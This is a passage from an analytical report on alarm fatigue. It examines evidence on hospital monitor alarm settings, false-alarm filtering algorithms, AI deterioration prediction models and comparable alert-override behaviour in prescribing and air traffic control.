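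That is about one extra patient in 25. The likely reason is that nurses had been acting on the earlier alarms, perhaps by waking the patient or adjusting the oxygen, before the saturation fell further. So some alarms that look unnecessary afterwards may have been useful because somebody responded. A hospital that tracks alarm counts but not patient outcomes would record the lower limit as a success.

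The Mayo team checked how much time the infants spent in the target range, which was 50 per cent both before and after the project. This is a weak check, because the infants could have had more deep falls below the range and fewer mild rises above it without changing that figure.

### A short delay before the alarm

Many alarms have a cause that ends within seconds. If a monitor waits ten more seconds before sounding, it prevents every alarm whose cause ends in that time and delays every other alarm by ten seconds. The number of alarms a delay prevents therefore depends on how long their causes last.

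Published alarm durations allow a rough estimate of how many alarms a longer delay before sounding would remove. In the Kenyan newborn unit, an extra eight seconds would have removed about half of the audible alarms. In the Dutch unit with single rooms, an extra ten seconds would have removed half of the critical low-oxygen alarms, and an extra six seconds would have removed half of the alarms for a slow heart rate.

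The Mayo figures provide a practical check on such estimates. With the old sensor, lengthening the delay for low readings from 10 to 20 seconds was associated with a fall from 10 to 6 alarms an hour, or 40 per cent. With the new sensor, there was no fall. Averaged across the two comparisons, alarms fell from 9 to 7 an hour, or 22 per cent. A delay on low readings can't remove alarms for high ones, which is one reason to expect it to cut alarms by less than half.

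The earlier example shows what the patient loses when saturation drops suddenly from 96 to 84 per cent and the monitor averages over ten seconds.

| Lower limit | Delay | Time from the drop to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 seconds | about 15 seconds |
| 90% | 20 seconds | about 25 seconds |
| 88% | 20 seconds | about 27 seconds |
| 86% | 20 seconds | about 28 seconds |

The Mayo unit moved from the settings in the first row to those in the last, so the yellow alarm would come about 13 seconds later for an infant with such a drop, mostly because of the delay setting. The lower limit can also prevent an alarm altogether, which the table doesn't show. For example, a saturation that fell to 87 per cent and stayed there would trigger an alarm under the old settings but not the new ones.

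A delay is therefore most dangerous for patients whose oxygen falls steeply, because they need help quickly, while a wider limit is most dangerous for those whose oxygen stays slightly low for a long time, because the alarm may never sound. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman estimated from their trial data that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit, but would have delayed warnings of sudden, severe falls.

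In the larger Philadelphia study, a ten-second delay would have added less than 2 per cent to the median response time for ordinary alarms, but 14 per cent to the time for lethal heart rhythms. Long delays are therefore reasonable for mild oxygen dips but much less so for a stopped heart.

Even a successful delay may leave most alarms unnecessary. Görges and colleagues, who proposed delays for an adult intensive care unit in 2009, recorded 1,214 alarms in 200 hours. According to Paine and colleagues, 5 per cent of these, or about 61, were actionable. If a delay removed half of the other 1,153 and none of the 61, about 640 alarms would remain. Roughly 10 per cent of those would be actionable, so nurses would still be right to doubt most of them.

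### Limits that fit the patient

Changing the default limits affects every patient on a unit, including those for whom the old limits were right. Adjusting the limits for one patient avoids this and can remove many alarms at once. The San Francisco patient whose heart rate hovered around the default limit of 130 is a clear example. But somebody has to notice the pattern, choose a new limit, and change it again when the patient's condition changes.

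Software can prompt nurses to change alarm limits. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of Alarm Advisor, a Philips program, in a 56-bed medical intensive care unit at Yale. When a nurse silenced an alarm at the bedside, the program checked the previous 30 minutes. If staff had silenced the same alarm five times, or the reading had been outside its limit for more than 20 per cent of that time, the program opened a window where the nurse could change the limit or dismiss the prompt.

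| Alarm type | Per bed per hour, before | Per bed per hour, after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.91 | 9.3% |
| Breathing rate | 1.46 | 1.29 | 11.8% |
| Oxygen saturation | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.3% |
| Arterial pressure | 5.36 | 4.51 | 15.9% |
| All four types | 3.82 | 3.64 | 4.7% |

The rate for arterial pressure counts only the hours when patients had a pressure line in an artery, so it exceeds the rate for all four types together. The fall in oxygen alarms was too small to distinguish from chance. The year before the study, the unit had lowered its oxygen limit to 88 per cent and lengthened the delay to 15 seconds, which may have eliminated the oxygen alarms that were easiest to prevent.

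An overall cut of 4.7 per cent is about four fewer alarms per bed per day, which a nurse would hardly notice. The program did more for extreme cases. After its introduction, no bed had more than 30 medium-priority heart rate alarms in an hour. Fewer nurses also reported that someone had ignored an important alarm. But the researchers did not measure response times, and they compared only the two months before with two months after. Philips, which makes the program, trained the nurses and employed some of the authors.

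*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in Ashdod, Israel, where, as in Philadelphia, doctors had held the authority to change alarm limits. The hospital trained the nurses in two intensive care units and let them set the limits themselves. In the children's unit, the share of nurses who said they regularly did so rose from 10 to 50 per cent. In the adult unit it rose only from 10 to 17 per cent, and a third of staff there still found the task complicated.

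The main risk of fitting alarm limits to a patient is that the right limit can change. A limit that a nurse raises after an operation may be too high the next morning, and a colleague on the next shift may not know about the change. The Ashdod programme had no routine for senior staff to check the settings at the start of a shift. Ruppel and colleagues looked for deaths and resuscitations linked to alarm settings and found none, but two months on one unit is a short time to look for rare events.

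### Pagers and monitor watchers

A hospital's last chance to intervene comes after the monitor triggers an alarm. It can delay the page to the nurse until the alarm has lasted for a set time, or have a monitor watcher call the nurse only when an alarm looks real. Paine and colleagues found one study of pagers, in which the number of alarms seemed to decline, but the researchers did not test whether the trend was statistically significant or how it affected patients. None of the eight studies examined a dedicated watcher.

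In principle, a watcher could greatly reduce the false alarms that reach nurses without any change to the monitors. In the invented 20-bed unit, the monitors produce about 288 false alarms and 4 true ones a day. If a watcher recognised nine out of ten false alarms and passed on everything else, the nurses would receive about 29 false alarms and 4 true ones. The share of true alarms would rise from 1.4 to about 12 per cent.

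The result depends on how well the watcher performs after hours of false alarms. If the watcher also dismissed one true alarm in ten, the unit would miss a true alarm about every two or three days, whereas the monitors themselves miss an emergency about every 25 days. Massachusetts General Hospital introduced watchers together with several other changes, so their effect there can't be separated from that of the other changes.

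### Do nurses respond faster?

The table compares what researchers measured. For the Eliminating Monitor Overuse trial, it lists the registered outcomes.

| Study | Alarm counts | Nurses' responses | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight studies reviewed by Paine and colleagues | Lower in seven, no earlier count in one | None reported | Five checked safety, with mixed results |
| Eliminating Monitor Overuse trial | Not an outcome | Not an outcome | Length of stay and time on oxygen |
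| Wake Forest trial | None reported | None reported | 30 fewer minutes at low oxygen; no clear effect on deaths |
| McCauley and colleagues | 64% lower | Staff survey only | Time in oxygen target unchanged |
| Ruppel and colleagues | 4.7% lower for targeted alarms | Nurse survey only | No alarm-related adverse events in either period |
| Ron and colleagues | Recorded, but not an outcome | Observed | Not measured |

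Alarm counts are common because monitors store them automatically, but somebody has to watch or film nurses to learn how they respond. In Ashdod, pairs of nursing students observed them in half-hour sessions before and after the change. They counted any visible reaction from staff, including a glance at the monitor.

In the children's unit, staff responded to 65 per cent of monitor alarms before the change and 69 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. In the adult unit, the response rate fell from 64 to 45 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall appears in the article's detailed results, although its abstract gives an unchanged 50 per cent for that unit.

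The changes in alarm counts don't fit a simple account of alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more often when there are fewer alarms. In the adult unit, observers heard about 23 alarms per session from all devices before the change and 11 afterwards, yet staff reacted less often. In the children's unit, the count rose from 13 to 20, and staff reacted no less often than before. Each unit had only about a dozen sessions in each period, and the periods were a year and a half apart, so many other things could have changed. Few of the adult unit's nurses had started to set alarm limits regularly, so the new policy probably explains little of the fall in alarms there.

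Ron and colleagues suggest that staff had begun to respond more selectively. In the children's unit, for instance, nurses glanced from a distance more often and went to the bedside less. That would be an improvement if they skipped only harmless alarms, but the observers did not record whether they did. Response times rose slightly in both units, but the researchers left out responses slower than 20 seconds, the ones alarm fatigue should affect most.

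Survey results are little more encouraging. At the Mayo Clinic, the share of staff who reported that parents worried about slow responses fell from 51 to 32 per cent. But the share who had witnessed a delay in an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue barely changed, from 37 to 34 per cent. The question, as published, gives no time period, so someone who saw such a delay years earlier could still truthfully say yes.

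Fewer alarms don't lead to faster responses, possibly because most of the remaining alarms are still unnecessary. In the Mayo team's hour of observation, 27 of 179 yellow oxygen alarms (15 per cent) needed action. If the project removed 64 per cent of the alarms that stopped by themselves and left those that staff silenced unchanged, about 26 per cent of the remaining alarms would need action. That is an improvement, but nurses would still be right to expect most alarms to need no action.

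Cutting alarms may also save little time. On the surgical ward that Voepel-Lewis and colleagues studied, nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the quarter with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those in the quarter with the fewest. If fewer alarms removed that whole difference, nurses would respond 12 seconds sooner. The researchers found no link between response time and the number of false alarms. In Philadelphia, responses were much slower, so there was more time to save, but cutting alarms by more than 70 per cent did not speed them up.

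An effect on deaths would be even harder to show. Suppose 1 per cent of patients on surgical wards die in hospital, and a change to the alarms cut this to 0.8 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole wards. The Wake Forest trial, which its university describes as the largest of its kind, had nearly 3,700 patients in total.

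## Can better algorithms remove the false alarms?

Wider alarm limits and longer delays apply to every reading, whether a patient's oxygen has fallen or a baby's kick has disturbed the sensor. Software that examines the signals more closely might tell the two apart, and hospitals can use it in two ways. A filter reduces the number of alarms by checking each one the monitor triggers and silencing those that look false. A prediction model estimates which patients will get worse in the coming hours and sends its own alerts, which add to the total unless the hospital turns off others.

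### Checking the heartbeat against the pulse

Each effective heartbeat sends a wave of blood through the arteries. The wave shows up in the oxygen sensor's signal and, if the patient has a pressure line, in the arterial pressure. A loose electrode can make the ECG look as if the heart has stopped, but it doesn't affect the wave in these other signals.

Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, describe a simple filter that uses this fact. For an asystole alarm, it works as follows:

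1. The monitor finds no heartbeat in the ECG for at least four seconds and triggers the alarm.
2. The filter checks the quality of the arterial pressure signal or, if there is none, the oxygen sensor's signal.
3. If the signal is good and shows a regular pulse, the heart must be beating, and the filter silences the alarm.
4. If the signal is poor or missing, the alarm sounds.

The last step matters because a flat pulse signal can mean either a detached sensor or a stopped heart. For alarms about a fast or slow heart rate, the filter calculates the rate from the pulse and silences the alarm if that rate would not trigger it.

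Clifford and colleagues warn that this check is poorly suited to ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation. In ventricular tachycardia, some beats may pump too little blood to produce a detectable pulse, so the pulse rate can look normal during a dangerous rhythm. A run of six fast beats also lasts only about three seconds, which barely changes an average rate.

### The 2015 challenge

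The simple filter was a sample entry in a public competition, described in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015). The organisers collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening rhythms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. At least two experts reviewed each alarm independently, and the organisers used only alarms on which at least two thirds of them agreed. The 38 teams received 750 labelled alarms to develop their filters, and the organisers kept the other 500 for the test.

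The score penalised a silenced true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm that still sounded:

Score = 100 × (true alarms kept + false alarms silenced) ÷ (true alarms kept + false alarms silenced + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms silenced)

The test contained 157 true alarms and 343 false ones. A filter that let every alarm through would have scored 31, and one that silenced every alarm would have scored 30. A sample entry based on the pulse check silenced 38 per cent of the false alarms but also 14 per cent of the true ones, which gave it a score of 45. The winners, Plešinger and colleagues, silenced 88 per cent of the false alarms and 8 per cent of the true ones, which gave them a score of 81.39.

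The winning filter silences about 24 false alarms for every true one. Under the score's weighting, this is a large gain. But if missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier threshold example, the filter would do more harm than good.

A separate part of the competition gave filters another 30 seconds of data after the alarm. The best entry silenced 80 per cent of the false alarms and only 1 per cent of the true ones. This part used only 250 recordings, so 1 per cent is one true alarm, or at most two. Clifford and colleagues suggest that regulators might reconsider how late an alarm may sound. But 30 seconds is a long wait for a patient whose heart has stopped, and Drew and colleagues had rejected a delay of that length for ventricular tachycardia.

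The competition's organisers took at most three alarms of each type from each patient, spaced at least five minutes apart. This kept a few patients from dominating the results, but it also left out the frequent repeated alarms of a real unit, such as the 5,725 from one San Francisco patient. Much of the research used the same recordings. Of the 28 publications on false rhythm alarms in the 2022 review *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, 20 came from this competition.

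### Ventricular tachycardia alarms in 2025 and 2026

Ventricular tachycardia was the hardest alarm for the best teams in 2015, and recent work has concentrated on it. Most of that work uses VTaC, a benchmark of 5,037 expert-labelled alarms, 71 per cent of them false. In the usual real-time test, a filter can use only the data from the ten seconds before the alarm.

The best real-time score so far appears to be 85.08, from Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*. They trained a neural network to both classify the alarm and reproduce the patient's arterial pressure using a simple physical model of blood flowing into elastic arteries. A moving electrode produces no pressure wave, so if the network treats the movement as heartbeats, it reproduces the pressure badly, and training corrects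 it. Once trained, the network classifies an alarm in four milliseconds or less without the physical model.

The researchers credit the physical model with most of the improvement, but a version that reproduced the signals with an ordinary network scored 84.16, less than a point lower and within the variation between training runs.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, put more weight on keeping true alarms. Their filter can keep an alarm, silence it, or defer it for review. The user sets a limit on the share of silenced alarms that may be real. *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (2025) has the most impressive results, but its filter also uses data from after the alarm.

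| Filter | Data used | False alarms silenced | True alarms silenced | False alarms silenced per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier real-time network | 10 seconds before the alarm | 86% | 8% | 27 |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 10 seconds before | 87% | 4% | 52 |
| Syed and Yasaei, 5% limit | 10 seconds before | 75% | 1.5% | about 125 |
| Syed and Yasaei, 10% limit | 10 seconds before | 87% | 9% | 25 |
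| *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* | 6 minutes, including after the alarm | 98% | 6% | 41 |

Except in the Syed and Yasaei rows, the share of false alarms silenced is calculated from each filter's published sensitivity and PPV, assuming the same mix of alarms as in the official test set.

That test set has only 137 true alarms. The best earlier network silenced about eleven of them and the one by Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues about six, so about five alarms account for most of the five-point lead. Syed and Yasaei's own model scored 83.33, and they found that the earlier network's score was within their margin of error. They also point out that VTaC contains no patient identifiers, so researchers can separate the training and test data by recording but not by patient. The same person could appear in both, which would inflate the results.

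Missing or noisy signals are another problem. When Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues removed the oxygen sensor's pulse signal, the score fell by about 5 points. Replacing that signal with noise lowered the score by more than 6 points, and replacing both it and the arterial pressure signal with noise lowered it by 10. A restless patient can disturb the electrodes and the finger clip at once, so a filter may do worst when the monitor makes most of its errors.

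### What a filter would change on a real unit

In March 2013 the San Francisco monitors produced 3,352 false and 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. If the 2026 network performed as well there as on the benchmark, about 440 of the false alarms and 480 of the true ones would still sound. About half of the remaining alarms would be true, up from 13 per cent.

The network would also silence about 21 true alarms. Only 12 episodes that month were long enough to need treatment under the guidelines, and if the filter missed those as often as any others, it would silence about one every two months. It might miss fewer, because long episodes may be easier to recognise and a filter that keeps checking would have more chances to let the alarm sound. A benchmark that labels alarms only as true or false can't confirm this.

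A unit with such a filter would hardly be quieter. The San Francisco monitors produced 381,560 audible alarms that month, and only 11,251 were false alarms of the six rhythm types that Drew and colleagues checked. A perfect filter for all six would have removed about 3 per cent of the audible alarms. It would mainly help nurses trust the most urgent alarms, which may matter more than reducing the total.

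### How safe is safe enough?

Before letting software silence alarms, a hospital would want to know how often it will silence a real one. Syed and Yasaei's 5 per cent limit means that, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than 5 per cent of the silenced alarms should be real. The share of all real alarms that the filter silences can be very different. In their pooled tests, the 5 per cent limit silenced 105 of 4,323 real alarms, or 2.4 per cent. The 10 per cent limit silenced 690, or 16 per cent, because it silenced so many alarms in total.

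A stricter limit on the share of true alarms among those a filter silences takes more labelled alarms to verify. Suppose a filter silences n alarms and experts find that all were false. If the real share of true alarms among them were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Ruling out a share of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence therefore requires 59 silenced alarms, all found to be false, and ruling out 1 per cent requires 299.

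Researchers usually try many settings and keep the best, which makes a lucky result more likely. Syed and Yasaei tested 885 settings and corrected for all of them, which raised the number of alarms required without a single error from 59 to 191, and from 299 to 974. In a stricter check, they chose the setting on one set of alarms and tested it on another, and only 1 of 15 runs met the 5 per cent limit. When they first used other data to narrow down the settings, 8 runs did. A 2 per cent limit was almost never achievable.

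The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, but the 5,037 alarms come from only 2,260 recordings. The same settings passed in a further analysis that allowed for this, although the authors treat that analysis as a check, not a second guarantee. Their software is not connected to any clinical system.

A system could show staff how likely a doubtful alarm is to be false instead of silencing it. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, calculate this from four factors: the sensor's battery, the age of the electrodes, whether the patient has left the bed, and whether the patient has changed position. They weighted all four equally and tested the system only in a simulation with four patients, so its percentages are not measured probabilities. Staff would also have to enter half of the inputs by hand, such as when they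 last changed the electrodes. And if nurses match their responses to how reliable they think an alarm is, labelling it "90 per cent likely to be false" could have nearly the same effect as silencing it.

### Filters that clinics already use

Filters are routinely used for small heart monitors implanted under the skin, which record suspicious rhythms and send them to a clinic. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* draws on data from 140 American clinics and describes software from the device maker Medtronic that hides from clinicians any episode it classifies as false. According to *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions*, such software removed 88.2 per cent of false detections of fast rhythms and 97.4 per cent of false pauses in validation tests, while keeping more than 99 per cent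 of the true ones.

These results are much better than those for bedside alarms, but the task is easier. The software can examine a complete episode, and no nurse needs an immediate answer. It was also trained on far more data, with over 60,000 labelled episodes of fast rhythms and 24,000 of pauses, compared with about 4,000 alarms in the training part of VTaC. Results from an implanted monitor don't directly show how well a bedside filter will work, but they suggest that more labelled data would help.

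### Why labels are scarce

Researchers train a filter on alarms that experts have already labeled true or false. The experts examine the signals around each alarm, and two or more must usually agree. The labels only describe whether the monitor was right, not whether the patient needed treatment. Most of the 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco were for episodes too short to treat, and a perfect filter trained on such labels would still let them all sound.

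A filter that also silences nuisance alarms needs labels that record whether staff had to act. Klopfenstein and colleagues found no public dataset with such labels. Most well-known intensive care databases leave out alarms or contain only the alarm limits. At the Charité in Berlin, the central station kept its alarm logs for only 90 days, so the researchers regularly copied them onto a USB stick. They also converted the logs from the manufacturer's format.

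Their labelling rules are based on whether a patient's breathing support or medication changes soon after an alarm. The researchers ranked breathing-support devices by invasiveness, from no device at level 1 to a breathing tube at level 9. If the patient moves up a level within a set time, a computer can label the alarm actionable without expert review.

The rules can only use what staff record promptly and in a standard form. Klopfenstein and colleagues left out repositioning the patient, for example, because staff often record it late or not at all. If an alarm prompts a nurse to turn a patient onto his side and his oxygen recovers, the alarm may therefore still count as nonactionable. Conversely, a drug change that staff had already planned can make a needless alarm look useful.

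These errors could build up once a filter is in use. The filter would learn to silence alarms that staff had ignored or dealt with by hand. Nobody would then respond to those alarms, so later records would contain even more evidence that they needed no response. A hospital could guard against this by letting a random sample of the silenced alarms sound anyway, or by having experts review them.

### Predicting who will get worse

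Prediction models look for patterns that a single alarm limit misses. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), a nursing leader gives the example of a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm might sound only at 125. A model can factor in the rise sooner, along with a slight fever, a nurse's note about vomiting and a history of cancer. The patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment.

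A nurse can't check a prediction the way she can check a rhythm alarm. If she finds a patient talking after an asystole alarm, she knows the alarm was false. A patient who seems well after a sepsis alert may still develop sepsis, so she can't tell whether the alert was false or early. If treatment then prevents the illness, a correct alert will look false in the records.

Wong and colleagues (2021) found that a widely used sepsis model from Epic, which makes electronic health records, performed badly at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model flagged 18 per cent of all hospital stays, but only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. That should make it fit local patients better, but it also makes a good result at one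 hospital weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

Newer evaluations look at deaths as well as accuracy. Columbia University developed a system called CONCERN, which looks for patterns in how nurses document their care. A nurse who is worried about a patient may check on him and write notes more often, even before his vital signs change. According to the university's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, in a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients, the system recognised worsening patients almost two days earlier than the usual methods, cut the risk of death by more than 35 per cent and shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day. If the system picks up nurses' worries, part of its value may be that it gets other staff to act on them.

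Nahass and colleagues evaluated a system that calls the hospital's rapid response team, the specialists who come to patients in sudden danger, when an AI-based risk score is high enough, without anyone at the bedside having to decide. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that the system was associated with fewer deaths in hospital and more calls to the team.

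The extra calls make it plausible that the system changed patients' care, but they don't show that it caused the fall in deaths. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed. Deaths may already have been falling, or the later patients may have been less ill. Rapid response teams also often discuss with dying patients and their families whether to continue treatment, and if a patient then moves to a hospice and dies there, the death doesn't count as a hospital death.

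An automatic threshold allows a better test of whether the calls save lives. Patients who score just above and just below it are nearly equally ill, but only those above it trigger a call. If the calls save lives, deaths should fall among patients just above the threshold once the system starts, but change little among those just below. A fall of the same size in both groups would suggest another cause.

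### Does a new alert replace old ones?

An automatic call moves the work of sorting alerts from the ward nurse to the team. Duke University's hospital did something similar in a sepsis project that began in 2016. Staff there had learned to dismiss an older system's pop-up alerts, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The new model sent more targeted alerts to rapid response nurses, who then informed the doctors. This spares ward staff some interruptions if the hospital also turns off the pop-ups and the team has time for the calls.

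Elsewhere, nurses describe new systems that added alerts without replacing the old ones. At UC Davis Health in California, cancer nurses tried a wearable sensor called the BioButton, which sent frequent, vague alerts. According to DistilINFO, the hospital dropped it after about a year because nurses noticed important changes sooner than the device did. The same article quotes an intensive care nurse at another Californian hospital, who estimates that half of the alerts from a central monitoring system are false. If so, they are far more reliable than most bedside alarms. But hospital policy requires nurses to check every one, so they can't put off an alert that is probably false to stay with a sicker patient.

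A few false alerts may be enough to change how a nurse responds. In American Nurse, a nurse says that after three false alarms in a month from an AI system, she has started to delay her response while she works out whether an alert is real. Three in a month is far fewer than a bedside monitor produces. Perhaps she expected more from the new system, or each false alert took much longer to rule out.

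The DistilINFO article, Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, and a magazine from the union National Nurses United all quote the same cancer nurse, Melissa Beebe of UC Davis. Her complaints may well be typical, but the three articles are not independent evidence.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, November 2026), a small study of how hospitals bring AI tools into nursing, also draws on members of that union. Wells and Park wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. While she is checking on one patient, an alert from a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another who might fall. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night and has to correct the errors in AI-written summaries. Wells and Park argue that hospitals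 often give nurses such tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

The study included eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are. Nurses also complained about Timpani, scheduling software that the company HCA uses in more than 130 hospitals, and said it had once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. HCA replied that the views of 16 union members can't show how well the software works, and that it saves nurse managers a great deal of time. If the nurses' account is right, the software may have affected responses to alarms more than another alert would, since nurses in Philadelphia took three times as long to respond when they had more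 than two patients instead of one.

Hospitals have a practical reason to keep the old alerts when they add new ones. Before turning an alert off, a hospital needs to know whether the new system catches the emergencies the old one caught. To find out, it has to run both, which could take months because emergencies are rare. It could avoid the extra interruptions by recording the new system's alerts during that time without sending them to anyone, then switching systems on a fixed date.

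## Does the same thing happen when people review other automated alerts?

People in other jobs also work with automated warnings that seldom require action. Doctors override most drug alerts, air traffic controllers leave many collision warnings unanswered, and programmers approve nearly everything an AI agent asks to do. Alarm fatigue may explain these responses, but people who judged every alert correctly could respond at similar rates. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how many of the alerts mattered, whether people missed those alerts, and whether earlier false alerts caused them to do so.

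### Drug alerts and reminders

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the prescription against the patient's record and may show a pop-up alert about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose. The doctor can accept or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), prescribers observed at work in an English hospital overrode 69 per cent of 199 alerts.

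Many medication alerts are not worth acting on. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, only 105 of 1,799 alerts, or 5.8 per cent, were both correct and relevant to the patient. If that is the positive predictive value, a doctor could correctly override about 94 per cent of alerts.

Some overrides are still mistakes. Poly and colleagues report that experts judged between 29 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The experts evidently applied different standards. For alerts about drug combinations in intensive care, one study found none of the overrides appropriate, while two others found 82 and 84 per cent appropriate. One intensive care study found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. So doctors do override alerts that matter, but these figures don't show that earlier false alerts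 led them to do so.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) investigated the cause of this fatigue using the records of 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received 326,203 drug alerts and almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. They typically accepted about one reminder in five and almost no drug alerts.

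Clinicians who had more patients or more visits in a year accepted as large a share of reminders as other clinicians. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10 per cent with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Ancker and colleagues could not check whether each alert was useful, so they used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts.

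Both results could occur even if clinicians trust the reminders. Clinicians may have time for only a roughly fixed number of reminders, however many appear. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 25 per cent of them acts on 0.75 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers acceptance by 30 per cent, to 17.5 per cent, the clinician acts on 0.70 per visit, which is almost the same number. Low acceptance may also cause repeats, not just result from them, because a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to return at the patient's next visit.

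If clinicians became desensitised, they should accept a new reminder less often over time. Ancker and colleagues found no such decline for six new reminders. They cite an earlier study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. But in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, acceptance stayed between 60 and 66 per cent every year from 2020 to 2024. These alerts appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers.

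Prescribers also seem to have considered the patient when responding to the painkiller alerts. They overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, but only 4 per cent of those for other patients. This difference is hard to reconcile with the concern in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that overriding can become a habit, at least for alerts this specific. Some of these overrides may still have been wrong, because a patient who has tolerated a drug once may be harmed by it later.

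### Collision warnings in air traffic control

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar data on 495 of these alerts to look for a cry-wolf effect. Overall, 45 per cent of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28 to 58 per cent between control centres.

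Wickens and colleagues did not find more missed or late responses to true alerts at centres with more false alerts. Such an increase would be expected if false alerts made controllers careless. Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that any of the unanswered alerts were true. Often the controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert began.

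*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, had asked for the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. For aircraft flying between airports, controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of conflict alerts, yet none of these cases led to an operational error.

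Controllers had good reasons not to respond. About half the aircraft involved were on flights such as military training, where controllers had often agreed the flight paths beforehand. Almost a third of the alerts lasted only one radar update, or 12 seconds at most. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time. They watch the traffic on radar throughout, so the alert is mainly a backup, and doubts about it do little to weaken their own search for conflicts.

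The alerts were also much more reliable than most hospital alarms. With 45 per cent of them false, their PPV was 55 per cent, and even the worst centre had a PPV of 42 per cent. Most alerts were also true in Wickens and Colcombe's simulator experiment, yet student pilots complied less as false alarms became more common. The controllers may have been less affected because they had more experience and a better view of the traffic.

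The result might not hold where nearly every alert is false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace were false, a PPV of 0.6 per cent. American controllers may also get more needless alerts than the 45 per cent figure suggests. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were unnecessary, counting valid alerts that gave the controller no useful information.

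Air traffic controllers can fail to act on a true alert. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents. The conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026) concludes that the controller should have issued a safety alert to the crews but did not, and that doing so might have allowed them to avoid each other.

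Wilson (2026), in a companion presentation with the same title, notes that conflict alerts were common in that tower and calls desensitisation "a concern". Wilson describes other causes of a poor response. The controller was covering two positions, had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, and expected the helicopter crew to see the airliner and keep clear of it. The alert also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. There was little time to recover from any delay. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller, a pilot and an aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to respond to an alert.

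### Computer security alerts

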